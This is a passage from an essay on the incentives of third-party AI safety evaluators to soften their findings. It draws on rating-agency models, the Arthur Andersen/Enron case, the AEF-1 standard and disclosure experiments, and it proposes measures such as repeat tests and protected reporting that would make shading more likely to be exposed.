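Even a 5.6% chance of exposure can be hard to reach, because several things have to go wrong for the evaluator. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger ever becomes apparent, a 50% chance that someone then connects it with the report, and a 50% chance that the evidence proves shading rather than an honest mistake. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of exposure, which is just low enough for the evaluator to gain from shading.

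Confidential evidence makes it harder to trace an error and prove its cause. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with much of it redacted by Anthropic. The redactions included some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to redact them, but if METR misread the evidence, in either direction, outsiders would struggle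 to show it.

Because serious accidents are rare, an evaluator that shades its findings is even less likely to be exposed. If a faulty model has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident, the chance of one within five years is 4.9%. Over that period, the evaluator would gain from shading its findings even if every accident exposed it.

Delay also helps a dishonest evaluator, who keeps earning in the meantime. Suppose the $18 million is paid as $2 million a year for nine years.

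| When the exposure comes | Profit still to lose | Shading pays if the chance of exposure is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | $18 million | 5.6% |
| After 3 years | $12 million | 8.3% |
| After 6 years | $6 million | 16.7% |
| After 8 years | $2 million | 50% |

With a 1% annual risk of an accident and this schedule of earnings, the expected loss over the nine years is about $700,000, less than the client is worth.

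Reputation is a much better check on evaluators' reports about everyday capabilities than on those about catastrophic risks. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't write a certain kind of software, thousands of users may discover the error in the first week. An error about a catastrophic risk may take an accident to expose, so it can go unnoticed for years.

The evaluator can also lose its reputation only once, so shading many reports can pay even when shading one doesn't. If each shaded report has a 7% chance of being exposed, shading one brings in $1 million but has an expected loss of $1.26 million. Shading ten reports for ten such clients brings in $10 million. The chance that someone exposes at least one of them is 52%, so the expected loss is about $9.3 million, which is less than the gain. This assumes that the evaluator collects the money before anyone finds out.

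A nonprofit that takes no fees, such as METR, faces a similar choice. It could lose access to the next model after a harsh report, but softening its findings risks the trust of donors, journalists and governments. Neither has a price, so nobody can calculate the threshold for METR as neatly as for the invented firm.

Concern for reputation can also make an evaluator too strict. Missing a danger could ruin that reputation, but a false alarm usually goes undetected because the developer adds protections and nobody learns whether they were needed.

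### What economists learned from rating agencies

After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008, economists asked why rating agencies hadn't protected their reputations. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet modeled the problem in *Rating the Raters* (2009). Investors in the model can't tell whether an agency is committed to honesty or cares only about profit, so they judge it by how its past ratings turned out. An agency that cares only about profit can rate strictly for a while to win their trust, then use that trust to sell inflated ratings.

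In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, the agency sometimes inflates its ratings, and it always does so once its reputation is good enough. The result is a cycle in which trust builds, ratings become inflated, defaults follow and trust collapses.

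The evaluator's mix of income matters. If the invented evaluator's client were worth $6 million and everyone else $13 million, shading would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 46%. AI evaluators have so few possible clients that this is closer to their situation than the original $1 million and $18 million. Because of the cycle, a spotless record isn't enough reason to stop checking. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet suggest having a central platform pay the agency instead of the issuer doing so, which is close to a pooled fund.

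*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models competition between credit rating agencies. In the model, agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting and when being caught would do little damage to their reputation. Investors can be worse off with two competing agencies than with one, because issuers can shop around.

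Competition among a larger number of AI evaluators may make the problem worse if developers can choose which evaluation to publicise and most readers take the system card at face value. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro find that paying credit rating agencies upfront and requiring every rating to be published would help considerably. Both measures are needed because an issuer that pays upfront could still withhold a bad rating.

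Both studies are theoretical, so they show when reputation could fail but not how often it does. They also assume that agencies want to make money, while some AI evaluators probably care more about safety than growth.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie use the case as a warning about financial dependence. They write that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

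Protecting Enron made no sense for Andersen as a whole. The firm earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, $27 million of it for work other than the audit, while its worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year. It was risking nearly $180 of other revenue for every dollar it earned from Enron.

Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office, and losing it would have hurt the careers of the partners who worked with Enron much more than it would have hurt the firm. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron questions. An evaluator's reputation protects readers only if staff who care about it can overrule those who look after the client.

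Andersen was punished severely once its role came to light. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never done any work for Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen was indicted and lost clients at the same time, so its collapse doesn't show what damage to its reputation would have done alone.

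Economists have tried to measure that damage by looking at the share prices of Andersen's other clients, which should have fallen if investors trusted the firm's audits less. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich reported in *Shredded Reputation* (2002) that these shares fell by about 2% more than expected in the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding, and that shares in clients of its Houston office fell further. In a 2008 study, Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree instead attributed the fall largely to other news in the same days and to the industries in which Andersen's clients were concentrated. It is therefore unclear whether the damage to Andersen's reputation lowered its other clients' share prices at all.

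In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey assessed audit quality by counting how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After adjusting for size, region, year and industry, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients made corrections more often than those of the other big audit firms. Corrections are an imperfect measure because some bad accounts never come to light, but an investor comparing the firms' records before Enron would have had little reason to avoid Andersen.

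In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms rather than rely on their reputations. The board can bar firms from auditing public companies.

### What AEF-1 asks

AI evaluators have no such board, but some have written their own standard, AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"). It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to NPR, Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the forum. Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, announced a forthcoming standard and listed speakers from Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

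*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter that Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed in September, also cites these three organisations as early adopters of AEF-1. METR used AEF-1 in its report on four companies. Transluce used it in an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, and has promised to use it again at OpenAI. SecureBio refers to it in its principles. Evaluators know best which conditions are practical, but by writing AEF-1 they also set the standard by which readers will judge them.

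AEF-1 combines conditions for the evaluation with a checklist the evaluator publishes alongside its results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of the conditions. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake the developer's competitors hold in it. On the checklist, the evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

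Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum's ties to the industry, thinks the standard is full of loopholes. The employment question covers only current jobs, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" about someone who left the developer last month or has an offer from it. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

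His best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. He also names Tom Cunningham, who had recently left OpenAI when he worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI. Cunningham's former job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist. Another case is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote the Transluce report on mental health, which evaluated the same model.

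These are real gaps, and the job talks deserve the most attention because the study of credit analysts found favouritism towards future employers. But METR itself disclosed the talks with Anthropic, and the general duty to disclose conflicts covers them even though the specific question doesn't. A fuller answer could read: "No. One of our evaluators has discussed a job with the developer since September and took no part in scoring borderline results."

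Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His examples show ties, but they don't show that the findings were biased. The assessment with the job talks weakens his argument, since it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is not a reassuring result for the company.

He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now set to work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't prevent the work. Bak-Coleman notes that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Panelists with ties to the maker of a competing product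 may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator can adopt it without the developer agreeing to anything. When OpenAI gave SecureBio a fifth of the testing days that AEF-1 suggests, SecureBio could publish the shortfall but couldn't extend the test. The forum's letter says that conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". For now, a developer that falls short mainly risks bad publicity, unless a contract makes the standard binding. A developer could write AEF-1 into the evaluation contract and give the evaluator a right to more time if the developer breaks its terms.

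### Assurance levels and independence policies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much an audit relies on the developer's word. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

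A label like this would make errors easier to trace. If an AAL-1 report names the statements that the auditor took on trust, and one proves false, readers know to blame the developer. The label also gives the auditor a convenient excuse, so the report should explain why the auditor couldn't check each statement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state such assumptions with their conclusions, and want the conclusions to lapse when the assumptions no longer hold.

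To protect auditors' independence, they call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. Unlike reputation, inspections by such a body can catch careless work before an accident exposes it.

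The field has few evaluators, and the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warns in a report that strict or concentrated credentialing could artificially limit their supply. It suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check. The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on the same problem and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

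Evaluators also set their own rules. METR, for example, promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It also has a less obvious tie to developers. It helped devise the approach of linking a developer's safeguards to its models' measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that approach. METR may therefore be assessing companies against ideas it helped spread, and could be either proud of those ideas or unusually alert to companies that misuse them.

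Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy and keeps editorial control over its report on OpenAI, apart from the redactions and the ban on results from internal models. But OpenAI does part of the conflict check on Transluce's staff, since it can screen them before they start. OpenAI has good reason to reject someone who owns shares in Anthropic but little reason to reject someone biased in OpenAI's favor, so Transluce has to check for that bias itself.

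### Whether disclosing a conflict changes behaviour

All these policies rely on disclosure, and experiments suggest that disclosure alone can backfire. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who could examine the jar up close.

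Advisers who earned more when the other person's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if this conflict of interest stayed hidden, and about $24 if the researchers disclosed it.

The people guessing discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they made larger errors and earned less money. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they hear, or because disclosing the conflict makes them feel entitled to look after themselves.

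An AI evaluator that discloses getting free tokens from the developer might then worry less about judging the model generously, because it assumes readers can make up their own minds. But readers can't easily tell from the disclosure whether "moderate risk" should have been "high".

The experiment is probably too pessimistic about AI evaluations, because its advisers had no reputation to protect and the people they advised couldn't ask a second expert. An AI evaluator that publishes its data also lets other researchers examine the evidence themselves.

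Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on a conflict of interest in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers in experiments the choice of whether to accept a conflict. More of them avoided it when they had to disclose it, apparently because they liked being able to say they had none. A disclosure requirement could likewise lead an evaluator to turn down a consulting contract or a gift of shares. It can't help with a conflict the evaluator can't avoid, such as needing the developer's consent to test its next model.

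A conflict policy should require staff to disclose a tie to the developer before they join an evaluation, when they can still end the tie or step aside, rather than in the final report.

### Whether evaluators lend developers credibility

Some critics think the arrangement helps developers more than it improves safety. They argue that an evaluation matters only if a bad result can stop a model, and that no outside evaluator has that power, yet developers can tell the public that independent experts have tested their models. They add that this shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show that it is safe.

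This objection gets some support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which says one purpose of outside assessments is to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. At a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, listed a related problem, the weak accountability of the audited company, among the main obstacles auditors face.

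Evaluators reply that without their work the public would know only what developers choose to reveal. Their strongest recent example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR concluded that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a conclusion that an evaluator that existed only to reassure people would not have published.

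They also argue that a law requiring tests would be useless if nobody knew how to carry them out. Evaluators who practise now under voluntary agreements make such a law easier to write and enforce. The more careful evaluators don't claim to be a substitute for regulation. METR has asked people not to treat its work as formal oversight, and Transluce writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and accountability.

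Anthropic benefited from METR's worrying report. McCandlish called it "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea" while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer can gain a reputation for openness from a critical report without acting on it. Publishing bad news therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator constrains the developer, though the report is no less valuable and the openness deserves some credit.

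The objection is strongest when a developer cites an evaluation without saying what result would have changed its plans, and much weaker if the developer committed to that beforehand. Because Anthropic wrote its own threshold, Cotra could publicly compare METR's findings with it, and anyone can now ask what the company did next. An evaluator can ask for a similar commitment before letting a developer use its name.

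### Raising the chance of exposure

Reputation can keep evaluators honest only if someone can find out when they aren't. Four measures could make exposure more likely, but they differ in how much they would help and how soon.

**Repeat tests by a second evaluator** would probably deter shading the most. If a second evaluator reruns a random 20% of results and has a 60% chance of noticing a softened one, the chance of exposure is 12%, more than twice the 5.6% needed to make shading unprofitable. The result also arrives within weeks, while the first evaluator still has nearly all its future earnings to lose. Gujarat's repeat measurements worked in a similar way. In AI, the second evaluator should also score the original transcripts, because shading often affects how an evaluator interprets a result rather than the result itself. Two honest evaluators will sometimes disagree, so it should take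 a pattern of leniency towards one client, rather than a single difference, to ruin an evaluator's reputation.

**Protected reporting by staff** comes next, because it can reveal things that no repeat test would find, such as a test that a manager cancelled or a paragraph removed from a draft. Suppose five people know that their director softened a finding, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 14%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to 4.9%, and softening the finding is worth the risk again. Staff therefore have to believe that they will be protected. Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation as another obstacle for auditors, and the forum's letter calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding. The developer's employees need protection too,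 as the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals suggests.

**Sealed full reports** help mainly after something has gone wrong. The evaluator deposits an unredacted copy with someone outside the developer's management, who can open it after an accident or on a fixed date. In the earlier example, this might raise the chances of tracing the error and of proving shading from 50% each to 90% each. The overall chance of exposure would then rise from 5% to 16%. If the accident comes six years later, though, shading is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 16.7%, so even this improvement might not be enough to deter it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators. A regulator is the better choice here because a board may prefer to keep the report sealed.

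**Published refusals** would do the least to expose a dishonest evaluator. They are part of meta-transparency and mostly show which requests the developer refused, not whether the evaluator softened the evidence it received. They do stop an evaluator from presenting a confident conclusion without revealing how narrow its test was. An evaluator whose contract allows it can start publishing refusals in its next report, since this takes only a few sentences and requires no second evaluator, regulator or new law.
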